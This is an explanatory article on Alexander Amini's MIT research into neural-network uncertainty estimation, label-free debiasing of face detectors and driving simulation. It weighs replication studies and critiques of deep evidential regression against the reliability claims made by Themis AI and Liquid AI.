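# Alexander Amini's MIT research on uncertainty estimation, algorithmic bias and driving simulation

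## Amini's research at MIT and the reliability claims built on it

Alexander Amini is a computer scientist who studies how to make neural networks reliable, especially in self-driving cars. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs roughly match the right answers. Amini earned a bachelor's degree in 2017, a master's in 2018 and a doctorate in 2022, all in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to his own page, *Alexander Amini*. He worked there in the laboratory of Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In 2021 he, Rus and Elaheh Ahmadi founded Themis AI, which sells software for estimating how much to trust a model's outputs. He is also Chief Science Officer of Liquid AI, a developer of small, efficient AI models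 that he founded with Rus, Ramin Hasani and Mathias Lechner, and he remains a research affiliate at MIT.

Amini did this research with others. Ava Soleimany, Wilko Schwarting, Sangeeta Bhatia and Rus wrote the 2019 paper on biased face detectors with him, and his slides credit it to "Amini/Soleimany et al." Schwarting, Soleimany and Rus also wrote *Deep Evidential Regression*, the 2020 paper on uncertainty, with him. Guy Rosman, Brandon Araki and Sertac Karaman were among his co-authors on driving research from 2018.

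### How an accurate network fails without warning

A phone app that sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs can use a network that produces two numbers, one per animal, which must add up to 1. *End-to-End Robust and Trustworthy AI Solutions*, Amini's 2022 slides for the US standards body NIST, uses the same two animals, with 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for dog. If the app is given a photograph of a horse, the two numbers must still add up to 1, so it may well return "dog, 0.8", which is also what it could return for a slightly ambiguous photograph of a dog.

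The horse is an unfamiliar input, but the app can also fail because of problems in its training data. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify the animal, and some have the wrong label. The data may include no pets photographed at night, or only a handful of hairless cats. Suppose the app classifies 9,900 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, and the 100 it gets wrong are all the hairless cats in the test. Its accuracy is 99%, even though it fails on every hairless cat.

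Researchers divide the resulting uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as the blur, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned and should shrink as relevant data is added. Another thousand photographs of hairless cats, for example, would probably help the app. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, such as the horse.

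A network can learn to estimate the noise fairly directly. Suppose its task is to predict a number $y$, say the distance to a parked car. It outputs a prediction $\mu$ and also a spread $\sigma$, and training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The left-hand term penalises a wide spread, and the right-hand term penalises errors that are large relative to the spread. For a given error, the sum is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict a wide spread where its errors on similar examples tend to be large. Training does not constrain $\sigma$ in regions with no training examples, so $\sigma$ may be small there without justification. Estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore requires another method.

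Whatever the method, its confidence estimates should be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches observed frequency: answers with a confidence of 80% should be right about 80% of the time, and 90% intervals should contain the truth about 90% of the time. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so a calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful on any given day. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Calibration results also apply only to the kind of data they were measured on, so good calibration on cats and dogs is no evidence of good calibration on horses.

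### Why the usual estimates take several runs

The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to ask more than one network. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Where the training data was plentiful they tend to agree, and where it was thin they have room to differ. With $N$ networks, the prediction is their average and the uncertainty is the variance around it:

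$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x), \qquad u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_i(x)-\bar{y}\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a car as 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres in one image, and 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres in another. The average is 20 metres both times, but the standard deviation is about 0.6 metres for the first image and 7 for the second, so a cautious controller would brake earlier for the second. However, networks trained on the same photographs can all make the same mistake, and the standard deviation is then small even though the estimate is wrong.

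Dropout sampling produces a similar spread of outputs from one network. The user runs the network $T$ times on the same input, switches off a different random set of its units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. This avoids training extra networks but still requires extra runs. If one run takes 30 milliseconds and a camera delivers 30 images a second, a single run just fits between images. Five runs in sequence take 150 milliseconds, during which four more images arrive. Running an ensemble in parallel avoids this delay but requires more hardware and memory.

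In *Capsa* (2023), Lolla, Elistratov and colleagues, including Amini and Rus, measured part of this trade-off by comparing methods on eight standard data sets where the task is to predict a number. Ensembles took roughly two to three times as long to train as dropout networks; on the slowest data set the times were 857 and 311 seconds. Ensembles also had the best score on all eight for negative log-likelihood, a measure that penalizes confident errors heavily. Anyone proposing a faster substitute therefore has to show that it keeps this advantage.

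Deep evidential regression (2020) is an attempt at such a substitute. One network, in one run, outputs a prediction and estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, which should rise on unfamiliar inputs. The debiasing variational autoencoder, or DB-VAE (2019), is a face detector that addresses the under-representation of some groups by identifying rare faces in the training data and picking them more often. VISTA (2020 and 2022) is a driving simulator for dealing with gaps in the data. It re-renders recorded drives from new positions so that a controller can practise recovering from mistakes that careful human drivers rarely make in the recordings.

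### The claims, and what Capsa measured

Early claims for this research were fairly cautious. In 2020, MIT News summarized the evidential method in *A neural network learns when it should not be trusted* by saying that faster uncertainty estimates "could lead to safer outcomes". In 2022, when Amini was Chief Scientific Officer of Themis AI, his NIST slides had the headings "Evidential uncertainty is well calibrated to errors" and "Strong increase in predictive uncertainty on out-of-distribution data". He cited only the 2020 paper for both. That October, Ahmadi, the company's chief executive, told an audience at MIT Startup Exchange (2022) that Themis was tackling AI risk in "safety-critical settings", and named autonomous vehicles and health care among the uses where a failure could be catastrophic.

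The boldest version of the reliability claims appeared in June 2025 in MIT News' *Teaching AI models what they don't know*, an article about Themis and its product Capsa, which wraps an existing model and flags outputs that look unreliable. In the article, Rus said the company could "offer guarantees that the model is working correctly". A quotation from Amini differs between two copies of the article, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on either version. On the MIT News page, he says that with Themis "any AI can forecast and predict its own failures, before they happen". In a 2025 copy on MIT's alumni site, the same quotation ends instead with the milder "Our software can make these systems more transparent."

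The MIT News article also overstates the face-detection work. It says Rus, Amini and their collaborators showed that their algorithm, which generated new data samples, "eliminated bias". Lolla and colleagues say the version in Capsa reduces bias, and that it resamples existing photographs rather than generating new ones. The article names telecom, oil and gas, and pharmaceutical uses for Capsa but doesn't give figures for how many errors the software catches or how many good outputs it wrongly flags.

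The Capsa paper describes software that wraps a neural network so that it returns one or more risk scores along with its usual prediction. The software treats all the layers before the last as a shared body and adds whatever each risk measure needs: an extra layer that outputs $\sigma$, dropout, or further copies of the model. It also changes the training objective to match. The scores cover aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and what the authors call representation bias, meaning that some combinations of features are much rarer in the data than others.

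Several of the experiments are demonstrations more than measurements. In a collection of celebrity faces, those that Capsa scored as rarest tended to have darker skin, darker lighting or a head turned from the camera, and the detector was less accurate on them. Feature combinations typical of dark-skinned men made up 1.49% of one face data set, and those typical of dark-skinned women 8.18%. The faces with the highest epistemic uncertainty were somewhat different and had sunglasses, hats or coloured lighting. Lolla and colleagues also relabelled a fifth of the sevens as eights in a collection of handwritten digits. The images with the highest aleatoric uncertainty were mostly these false eights, but included one digit that was mislabelled in the original data.

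The test closest to a safety claim used a network that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph. The researchers trained it on about 27,000 images of indoor scenes, then tested it on out-of-distribution images of outdoor driving. The score, area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen outdoor image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen indoor one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Ensembles scored 0.9989 and dropout 0.9986. A variational autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds an image and treats a poor copy as a sign of unfamiliarity, scored 0.8855. Combining it with dropout raised that to 0.9988. The researchers rank the combination first among the epistemic methods, partly because it needs less computation, but its score differs from that of ensembles by far less than the margins of error.

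These scores are high, but the test looks easy. Even the network's estimate of noise, which is not designed to recognise unfamiliar scenes, scored 0.9798 on it. Telling a living room from a street is a coarse distinction, and a car whose network was trained on streets will encounter subtler ones. The paper also reports a harder test, using images altered too slightly for a person to notice. The uncertainty scores separated altered from unaltered images better as the alterations grew.

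A score that separates failures from good cases also needs a suitable threshold before it can serve as a warning. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives an example in which a model scores every failure at 0.40 and every good case at 0.10. The scores separate the two groups perfectly, but a rule that flags everything from 0.50 upwards catches no failures. Somebody has to choose the threshold using labelled examples from the setting where the model will run, and that threshold may stop working when the setting changes.

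A guarantee in Rus's sense would need something stronger, such as a stated limit on the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong, and the conditions under which it holds. The Capsa paper gives no such limit. Its experiments cover images and tables of numbers but not language models, which MIT News reports many of Themis's customers now build. The paper cites deep evidential regression but does not benchmark it, so the results are not evidence for or against that method. The paper does support the narrower but useful conclusions that adding risk scores to an existing network is practical and that, on these data sets, the scores pointed to real problems more often than not.

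### Liquid AI's own models

Liquid AI also makes reliability claims. In its biography *Alexander Amini*, the company says his inventions have been "deployed on autonomous vehicles" and in drug discovery, but does not name a vehicle or a drug. According to a summary by MIT News, Hasani told TechCrunch that the company offers more "reliable, explainable and capable" models. He was speaking of a system built on liquid neural networks, in which each unit's response time changes with its input. Amini also contributed to this separate line of MIT research.

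Liquid AI's model reports are mostly about capability and speed. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company's engineers chose a design by trading off quality, response time and memory on phones and laptops. *Introducing LFM3* (2026) includes one result relevant to how a model handles the limits of its knowledge. On a test of factual knowledge, the 1.7-billion-parameter text model scored 92.93 for "non-hallucination" and 7.07 for accuracy. A model gets such scores by declining most of the questions. This is arguably the right behaviour for a small model that cannot answer them correctly, but it gives users little information.

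Liquid AI's *d1.2* (November 2026) reports a calibration test of the d1.2 decision models, which return a choice and a probability instead of free text. Over 22,505 questions from 13 benchmarks, the gap between stated probability and observed accuracy was 0.8 percentage points for the larger model and 1.2 for the smaller. Three competitors had gaps of 2.7, 3.7 and 7.2 points on the same questions. Liquid AI ran this comparison itself.

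A month earlier, Husain and Saha had tested the previous versions on 100 apartment-leasing assistant logs that people had already marked as good or faulty. They wanted at least 80% of flagged logs to be faulty and at least 80% of faulty logs to be flagged. The larger Liquid model could meet both targets at a suitable threshold, but the smaller one could not. No known documentation shows that any Liquid AI model uses the DB-VAE, deep evidential regression or VISTA.

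## Correcting bias in a face detector without group labels

A face detector decides whether an image contains a face. Recognition, which works out whose face it is, usually comes afterwards, so a person the detector misses won't be recognized. A detector trained mostly on one kind of face can miss other kinds more often, much as the pet app failed on hairless cats.

One way to correct the bias is to label every training photograph by skin tone, gender and other features, then even out the numbers. MIT's *Debiasing Facial Detection Systems* (2026), a lab exercise from Amini's deep learning course, objects that labelling a large collection takes too much work and that the labellers have to know in advance which features to look for. They wouldn't label hats, for example, if nobody suspected that hats were a problem.

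In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) had tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They tested the programs on a dataset they had assembled, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Lighter-skinned people make up 53.6% of it, compared with 79.6% and 86.2% of two earlier benchmarks.

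*Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, a January 2019 paper by Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, tests their debiasing variational autoencoder (DB-VAE) on the same portraits. The DB-VAE finds rare faces without group labels. In a press statement printed by VentureBeat, Amini said that face datasets "often aren't properly vetted" and that this mattered more as police and security services adopted the technology.

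### How the DB-VAE picks its training faces

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. The numbers are called latent variables, and they represent features that the network learns without labels. A short list cannot hold every pixel, so training favours the features that help most in rebuilding a face, such as skin tone or the angle of the head. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent variable, and the decoder uses a value drawn at random from that distribution. The DB-VAE's encoder also classifies the image as "face" or "no face".

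Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = c_1 L_{\text{decision}} + c_2 L_{\text{rebuild}} + c_3 L_{\text{latent}}.$$

$L_{\text{decision}}$ penalises wrong decisions, $L_{\text{rebuild}}$ penalises differences between the image and its copy, and $L_{\text{latent}}$ keeps the latent variables close to a standard bell curve. Only $L_{\text{decision}}$ applies to images without a face, because they have no skin tone and the detector doesn't need to treat them fairly.

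Before each pass through the data, the program runs all the training faces through the encoder and draws a histogram for each latent variable. Let $Q_i(x)$ be the frequency of the bin that face $x$ falls into on variable $i$. The chance of picking that face for training is then proportional to

$$W(x) = \prod_i \frac{1}{Q_i(x) + a},$$

where $a$ (the paper's $\alpha$) tunes the strength of the correction. Take a single latent variable, with a common face in a bin of frequency 0.40 and a rare face in a bin of frequency 0.01. At $a = 0.1$ the weights are $1/0.50 = 2$ and $1/0.11 \approx 9.1$, so the rare face counts about 4.5 times as heavily. At $a = 0.001$ it counts about 36 times as heavily. Without any correction, the common bin would supply 40 training faces for every one from the rare bin. The ratio falls to about 9 to 1 at $a = 0.1$ and to nearly 1 to 1 at $a = 0.001$.

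When there are several latent variables, the method multiplies their weights. A face that is this rare on two variables gets about 1,300 times the weight of one that is common on both, so a few very unusual photographs could dominate training. The course lab seems to use a gentler rule. According to comments in its code, students should keep the largest weight from any one variable instead of the product.

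Amini and colleagues changed one latent variable at a time and looked at the rebuilt face to see what each variable had captured. Some variables altered skin tone, hair or head angle, and others altered age or gender. The ten faces with the lowest weights had similar skin tone and hair colour and a forward gaze. The ten with the highest weights included faces with headwear, glasses, shadow, tilted heads and darker skin.

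### An earlier use in driving

The sampling formula came from research on self-driving cars, where bends in the road are the rare examples. In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 25 latent variables to steer from camera images. They used about four hours of driving around Boston, keeping a quarter of it for testing. On each pass, the program used only half of the training images and mostly dropped those with common features. The training loss reached its minimum in roughly half as many steps as usual. This is evidence that the network learned faster from recordings, but it doesn't show that a car would drive better.

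The researchers also used the network to detect unfamiliar scenes. It reconstructed each image 20 times from slightly different latent values, and an alarm went off if the difference between the reconstructions and the original was large relative to the spread among the reconstructions. They set the threshold so that 95% of the daytime training images fell below it. The alarm caught 97% of night-time images and every image from a malfunctioning camera. But it also went off on the remaining 5% of daytime training images. At 30 images a second, that rate would produce one or two false alarms every second, so a car would need some further rule before acting on them.

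### The test on parliamentarians' faces

The team trained the face detector on 400,000 small images, half celebrity faces from the CelebA collection and half other things from ImageNet, a general photo collection. They kept a fifth of these for validation, retrained each version from scratch five times, and tested on the parliamentarians. The variance in the table is across four groups: darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. The last column gives the square root of the variance, which is easier to read because it is in percentage points.

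| Setting | Mean accuracy (%) | Variance across groups | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95.13 | 28.84 | 5.4 |
| $a = 0.1$ | 95.84 | 25.43 | 5.0 |
| $a = 0.05$ | 96.47 | 18.08 | 4.3 |
| $a = 0.01$ | 97.13 | 9.49 | 3.1 |
| $a = 0.001$ | 97.36 | 9.43 | 3.1 |

The share of missed faces fell from 4.9% to 2.6%, or from roughly 62 of the 1,270 faces to 34. Accuracy improved most for dark-skinned men, though it never reached the level for light-skinned men. Accuracy for light-skinned men, already the highest, hardly changed, so the gap narrowed because the detector improved on other groups.

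These are good results for a method that uses no group labels in training, but the test measures only missed faces, not false alarms, because every image in the benchmark contains a face. (The paper calls its measure "precision", which normally means the share of detections that are correct.) A detector that accepted every image would score 100% for all four groups, with a variance of zero. The scoring is also lenient, because the program cuts each portrait into overlapping patches and counts a success if the detector accepts any of them. A false alarm on a necktie would count as finding the face. The validation images did include non-faces, and the paper plots overall accuracy on those images, which would expose a detector that accepted everything. But it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for each setting, so some of the gain could come from the detector becoming less strict.

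Skin tone in the portraits is also closely correlated with region. By Buolamwini and Gebru's figures, about 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned people sat in Nordic ones. A difference in accuracy between the two groups could therefore partly reflect cameras or photographers. Official portraits also have steady lighting and little variation in pose, so the benchmark barely tests detection of the shadowed faces and tilted heads that the DB-VAE also samples more often.

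### Rare faces and disadvantaged faces

The sampling weight depends on how rare a face is, not on how often the detector misses similar faces. According to MIT's lab notes, most CelebA faces belong to light-skinned women, yet the detector was most accurate on light-skinned men, so frequency in the training data evidently doesn't fully explain which faces it misses. A developer worried about one particular group may also find that much of the extra sampling goes to faces with hats and sunglasses. Amini and colleagues argue that a person who chooses the sensitive features by hand may choose badly, and that learning the features avoids the choice. That is a fair reply, but it is less convincing when someone already knows what the data lacks.

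The histograms also treat the latent variables as independent. Suppose a collection has 450 light-skinned women, 450 dark-skinned men, 50 light-skinned men and 50 dark-skinned women, and that the network has learned one variable for skin tone and one for gender. Each histogram then shows an even split of 500 and 500, so all 1,000 faces get the same weight and dark-skinned women remain at 5% of the training faces. This matters because the worst errors in *Gender Shades* were for a combination of skin tone and gender. The team used separate histograms because a joint histogram, with the lab's settings of 100 latent variables and 10 bins each, would have $10^{100}$ cells, nearly all of them empty.

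Resampling also cannot supply faces that are absent from the data. If a collection has 50 dark-skinned men, picking them 36 times as often shows the network the same 50 men more often. The team attributes the failure of dark-skinned men to catch up to this scarcity, and suggests that a larger training set might help.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest repeat is a small study by Kandge, Kandge and colleagues (2022), *De-biasing a Facial Detection System Using VAE*. It trained DB-VAEs on two collections, one of 110,000 images from the MIT course and another of about 300,000, and tested them on the parliamentarians. The DB-VAE did better than a plain network in all four groups with both collections, but its overall accuracy was about 71% with the course's images and 79% with the larger collection, far below the original 97%.

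Amigo Galán, Rivas Perea and Marks (2023), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition*, adapted the method to sort about 32,900 faces into eight expressions and averaged the results of ten runs. Balanced accuracy, which gives every expression equal weight, rose from 35.6% to 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 21.5% to 34.1% on disgust, which had 795 images, and from zero to 6.9% on contempt, which had 130. Accuracy on happiness, the most common expression, fell from 75% to about 67%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.8% to 46.7%. The rare expressions gained partly at the expense of common ones, a trade-off that did not appear in the original face test.

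Derman (2021) got the worst result in *Dataset Bias Mitigation Through Analysis of CNN Training Scores*, using the course code to classify faces as male or female. On validation images, the plain network scored 95% and the DB-VAE 96%, but on a new test set of 2,736 faces, the plain network scored 64% and the DB-VAE 49%. Accuracy on dark-skinned women was 61% with the plain network and 31% with the DB-VAE. The 49% looks like an error, because the published group scores average about 59% when weighted by group size, which is still below the plain network's 64%.

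This result is only weak evidence about face detection. The DB-VAE rebalances one class and leaves the other alone, which makes sense when the other class contains no faces. In Derman's version the classes were women and men, and only the women's photographs trained the latent variables. Derman was also proposing a rival method, which did better on women but cut accuracy on light-skinned men from 99% to 63% when both networks worked from cropped faces. The result does show that a model can score well in validation and still fail on new photographs, and that rebalancing doesn't necessarily help the group that most needs it.

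### Debiasing without labels since then

Researchers now usually compare such methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst. *NeuronTune* (2025) describes raising it without group labels as "challenging". In the usual CelebA version of the test, the model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and blond men are the rare group. A network can do well on average by treating "woman" as a clue to "blond", but fail on blond men.

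*Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that ordinary training classifies 95.6% of images correctly on average but only 47.2% in the worst group. Four methods that it lists as needing no group labels raise worst-group accuracy to 78.0–88.8%, while their average accuracy drops to 88.0–91.3%. With group labels, one method in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reaches 92.0% in the worst group. These results come from other methods on another task, but they support the general idea behind the DB-VAE that much of the gap can be closed without labelling the training set by group.

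Methods described as working without group labels often still depend on them outside training, though. One of the four methods, JTT, scores 81.1%. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) cites the same score but lists JTT as using group labels on the validation images, which developers use to choose settings. The paper's own method needs no group labels or retraining, but it raises the worst group's score only from 43.4% to 53.8%. Similarly, the DB-VAE trains without group labels, but the evidence that $a = 0.001$ works better than $a = 0.1$ comes from a benchmark that has them.

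Resampling is also limited when a feature is correlated with the right answer, as gender is with blond hair. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports that balancing the data helps in such cases, but only up to a point. *UNMASK* (2026), which covers text classifiers, found no method that was best on both of its tasks. For images, *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) attributes slow progress to inconsistent evaluation and provides shared code for 12 methods and 7 datasets.

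*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps between groups persist in the US standards body's latest tests of face recognition. For detection, the better evidence comes from FHIBE, a benchmark of more than 10,000 images that Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes as covering nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries or areas. Its developers report in *FHIBE* that the models they tested, including the face detector RetinaFace, tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though this varied by model and task. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), by contrast, YOLO11, which detects whole people, showed generally small gaps and did better on darker skin. Since a developer can't assume the size or even the direction of the gap, they have to measure it on a test set with group labels, even if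 the training set has none.

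## Deep evidential regression: one network that estimates its own uncertainty

Amini and colleagues designed deep evidential regression in 2020 to estimate uncertainty in a single run of a network, instead of the several runs that ensembles and dropout sampling need. Regression means predicting a number, such as a distance, rather than a category. Other researchers had already developed evidential deep learning for classification, in which a network outputs an answer and a learned amount of evidence for it. This amount acts like a count of imagined observations.

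### Four outputs for one prediction

Take the network that estimates the distance to a parked car. The version that estimates only noise outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The evidential version treats both of these as unknown. It outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a probability distribution over possible pairs of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The prediction and the two uncertainties follow directly:

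$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

Both uncertainties are variances, so their square roots are in metres. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$, just as the variance of an average is the variance of one measurement divided by the number of measurements. So $\nu$ is analogous to the number of measurements.

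Suppose the network outputs $\gamma = 20$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 8$. The aleatoric variance is then 4, so the aleatoric standard deviation is 2 metres. The epistemic standard deviation is 1 metre if $\nu = 4$ and 4 metres if $\nu = 0.25$. The network has to learn in training what $\nu$ should be, because $\nu$ isn't a count of actual measurements of the car.

### What training rewards

For each example with true answer $y$, training minimises

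$$L = -\log \mathrm{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

$\mathrm{St}$ is the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its three settings are the centre, the squared width and a number that controls the tails. The curve comes from averaging over all the pairs of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ that are possible under the network's output. This likelihood term is small when the curve gives the true answer a high probability.

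The rest of the formula penalises an error more heavily when the total evidence, $2\nu+\alpha$, is higher. For an error of 3 metres, the penalty is $30\lambda$ if the total is 10, but only $6\lambda$ if it is 2. A network that can't reduce an error can therefore reduce the penalty by outputting a lower total.

The developer sets $\lambda$ by hand. On a toy problem, Amini and colleagues found that uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs fell to zero as they lowered $\lambda$ and was inflated when $\lambda$ was high. They chose 0.01 for that problem and 0.1 for photographs. On the toy problem, they could check the choice by plotting the results outside the training data, which a developer who has only familiar data can't do.

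Some earlier evidential classifiers needed out-of-distribution examples during training. Deep evidential regression doesn't, which helps because it is hard to collect examples of everything a car might encounter. But without such examples, nothing in the loss directly trains the network to output high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

### The 2020 experiments

The team first compared methods on nine standard data sets, covering subjects such as concrete and wine. The evidential network had the best average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, on seven of them, and trailed ensembles by 0.01 and 0.02 on the other two. Its lead is weaker than these averages suggest, because ensembles tied with it on six of the nine by the paper's significance marking, and because the team took the scores for ensembles and dropout from earlier papers. The evidential network's predictions were not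 generally more accurate, and dropout had a lower average error on six data sets.

The gain in speed was much clearer. A prediction took about 0.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.5 milliseconds for an ensemble of five networks running in parallel.

A harder task was to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph of a room. The evidential network had 7.8 million weights and took 3 milliseconds per image, while a five-network ensemble had 39 million weights and took 10 milliseconds. Their typical errors were nearly the same. Calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. These figures support the heading "well calibrated" on Amini's 2022 slides, but only for indoor scenes like those in the training data.

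The network's uncertainty rose clearly when the researchers showed it outdoor driving scenes, but so did that of ensembles and dropout. The 2020 paper describes the evidential method as "on par" with them at detecting such unfamiliar inputs, and the method needs less computation. The network's uncertainty also rose as the researchers altered images in ways designed to cause errors.

Amini and colleagues say the main limitations include the need to tune $\lambda$ and the difficulty of removing evidence for wrong answers without also removing evidence for right ones. They expect people to trust models more as uncertainty estimates improve, and they recommend redundant systems that can catch mistakes independently.

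### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

A reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, doubted that the penalty in Amini and colleagues' paper measures missing knowledge. The penalty depends on training errors, which stay large where examples conflict, such as when two photographs look alike but the true distances are 15 and 25 metres. This conflict is noise, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. A region with no training examples produces no errors and therefore no penalty.

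The reviewer also objected that nothing guarantees high uncertainty far from the training data. Amini and colleagues agreed, but argued that their experiments supported the claim. They also ran the reviewer's suggested test, with the most noise in the middle of the data, and reported that the network could separate the two kinds of uncertainty there. For this test, though, they changed the penalty to use the error relative to the predicted spread, instead of the plain error used in their earlier experiments.

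The reviewer raised the paper's score but remained hesitant about accepting it, and wrote that the method seemed to work through a "serendipitous coincidence".

### Why data cannot separate the two uncertainties

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, identified a more basic problem. The network outputs four numbers, but a Student-t curve has only three parameters, so different outputs can produce the same curve. All the rows below have $\alpha = 3$ and the same $\gamma$. The last column gives the penalty for an error of 1, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

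| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Squared width of curve | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 3.2 |

All the rows assign the same probability to any given answer, so no amount of data can favour one row over another. The two variances add up to 3 in every row. Data can determine that total, but not how much of it comes from noise and how much from ignorance.

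The penalty determines $\nu$ instead, and always pushes it towards the smallest possible value. Fully minimising the loss would therefore classify all the uncertainty as epistemic, even in a region with a million training examples. More data doesn't remove this pressure, because noisy examples keep producing errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, even a perfect predictor misses by about 2.4 on average.

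Training slows before it reaches that limit, which helps explain why the method gives sensible results. Meinert and colleagues repeated the 2020 toy experiment, in which a network learns the curve $y = x^3$ from noisy points with $x$ between $-4$ and $4$. They trained 50 networks, each on 1,000 points. As in the original, epistemic uncertainty was high outside the range of the data.

They traced the pattern to the speed of training. Large errors push $\nu$ down quickly, and the errors in the first few passes through the data largely determined its final value. The epistemic estimate therefore mostly reflected how fast the network had learned each part of the curve. Networks often learn slowly where data is sparse, which would make the estimate a useful proxy for missing knowledge. But its size has no standard statistical meaning, and only comparisons between inputs are informative.

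The aleatoric figure was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 although the true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. As the table shows, a small $\nu$ can cause this by moving variance from the aleatoric column to the epistemic one. Given the values of $\alpha$ and the curve's width that Meinert and colleagues report, an aleatoric figure of 0.7 corresponds to a $\nu$ of about 0.03. That $\nu$ represents 0.03 of a virtual observation, although the network had trained on 1,000 real ones.

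Something similar seems to have happened with the photographs of rooms. When Meinert and colleagues re-ran the 2020 code, the epistemic score nearly matched the width of the Student-t curve, which the data does determine. They also trained a network that estimated only noise. With longer training, the spread it predicted separated indoor from outdoor images better, though its calibration got worse. This fits the Capsa results, where a plain noise estimate scored 0.98 on a similar test. Much of the success at spotting street scenes may therefore not depend on the evidential part of the method.

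### Partial repairs

Meinert and colleagues suggest using the width of the curve to measure aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the table, the new aleatoric measure is about 1.4 in every row, so data can determine it, but the new epistemic measure still ranges from 0.7 to 3.2.

They also divide the error in the penalty by the width of the curve, much as Amini's team did in its extra test for the reviewer. They tried this on data with a narrow spike in the middle and ten times as much noise on one side as on the other. With the original penalty, the epistemic figure included some of the noise on the noisier side. With the new one, the figure was roughly symmetric around the spike, as it should have been.

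A smaller correction is that, by the usual statistical reading, the total evidence should be $\nu + 2\alpha$, not $2\nu + \alpha$. A 2021 paper by Amini, Rus and others on driving with laser scanners had already adopted that version. None of these changes removes the ambiguity, and Meinert and colleagues say the changes "cannot fundamentally fix the underlying issue".

### Does the problem affect all evidential methods?

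Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the difficulty is more fundamental, because training data contains true answers but no "true" level of knowledge for the network to copy.

They illustrate this with coin tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, or 700 times in 1,000. A sensible learner would estimate 70% both times but be much less sure after 10 tosses. A common evidential loss for classification averages the error over many guesses drawn from the network's distribution. That average is lowest when every guess is 70%, so minimizing it leads to complete certainty after 10 tosses as well as after 1,000. Developers add a penalty against certainty to prevent this, but the penalty then influences the network's uncertainty estimate.

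In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues calculated the effect exactly for a wide class of evidential classifiers. For two classes with true probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the best possible network behaves as if it had seen about 100 examples, whether the real number is a thousand or a million. Its estimated uncertainty in the probability is about 3 percentage points, or about 0.3 points with a coefficient of 0.0001. On real images, they also found that the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

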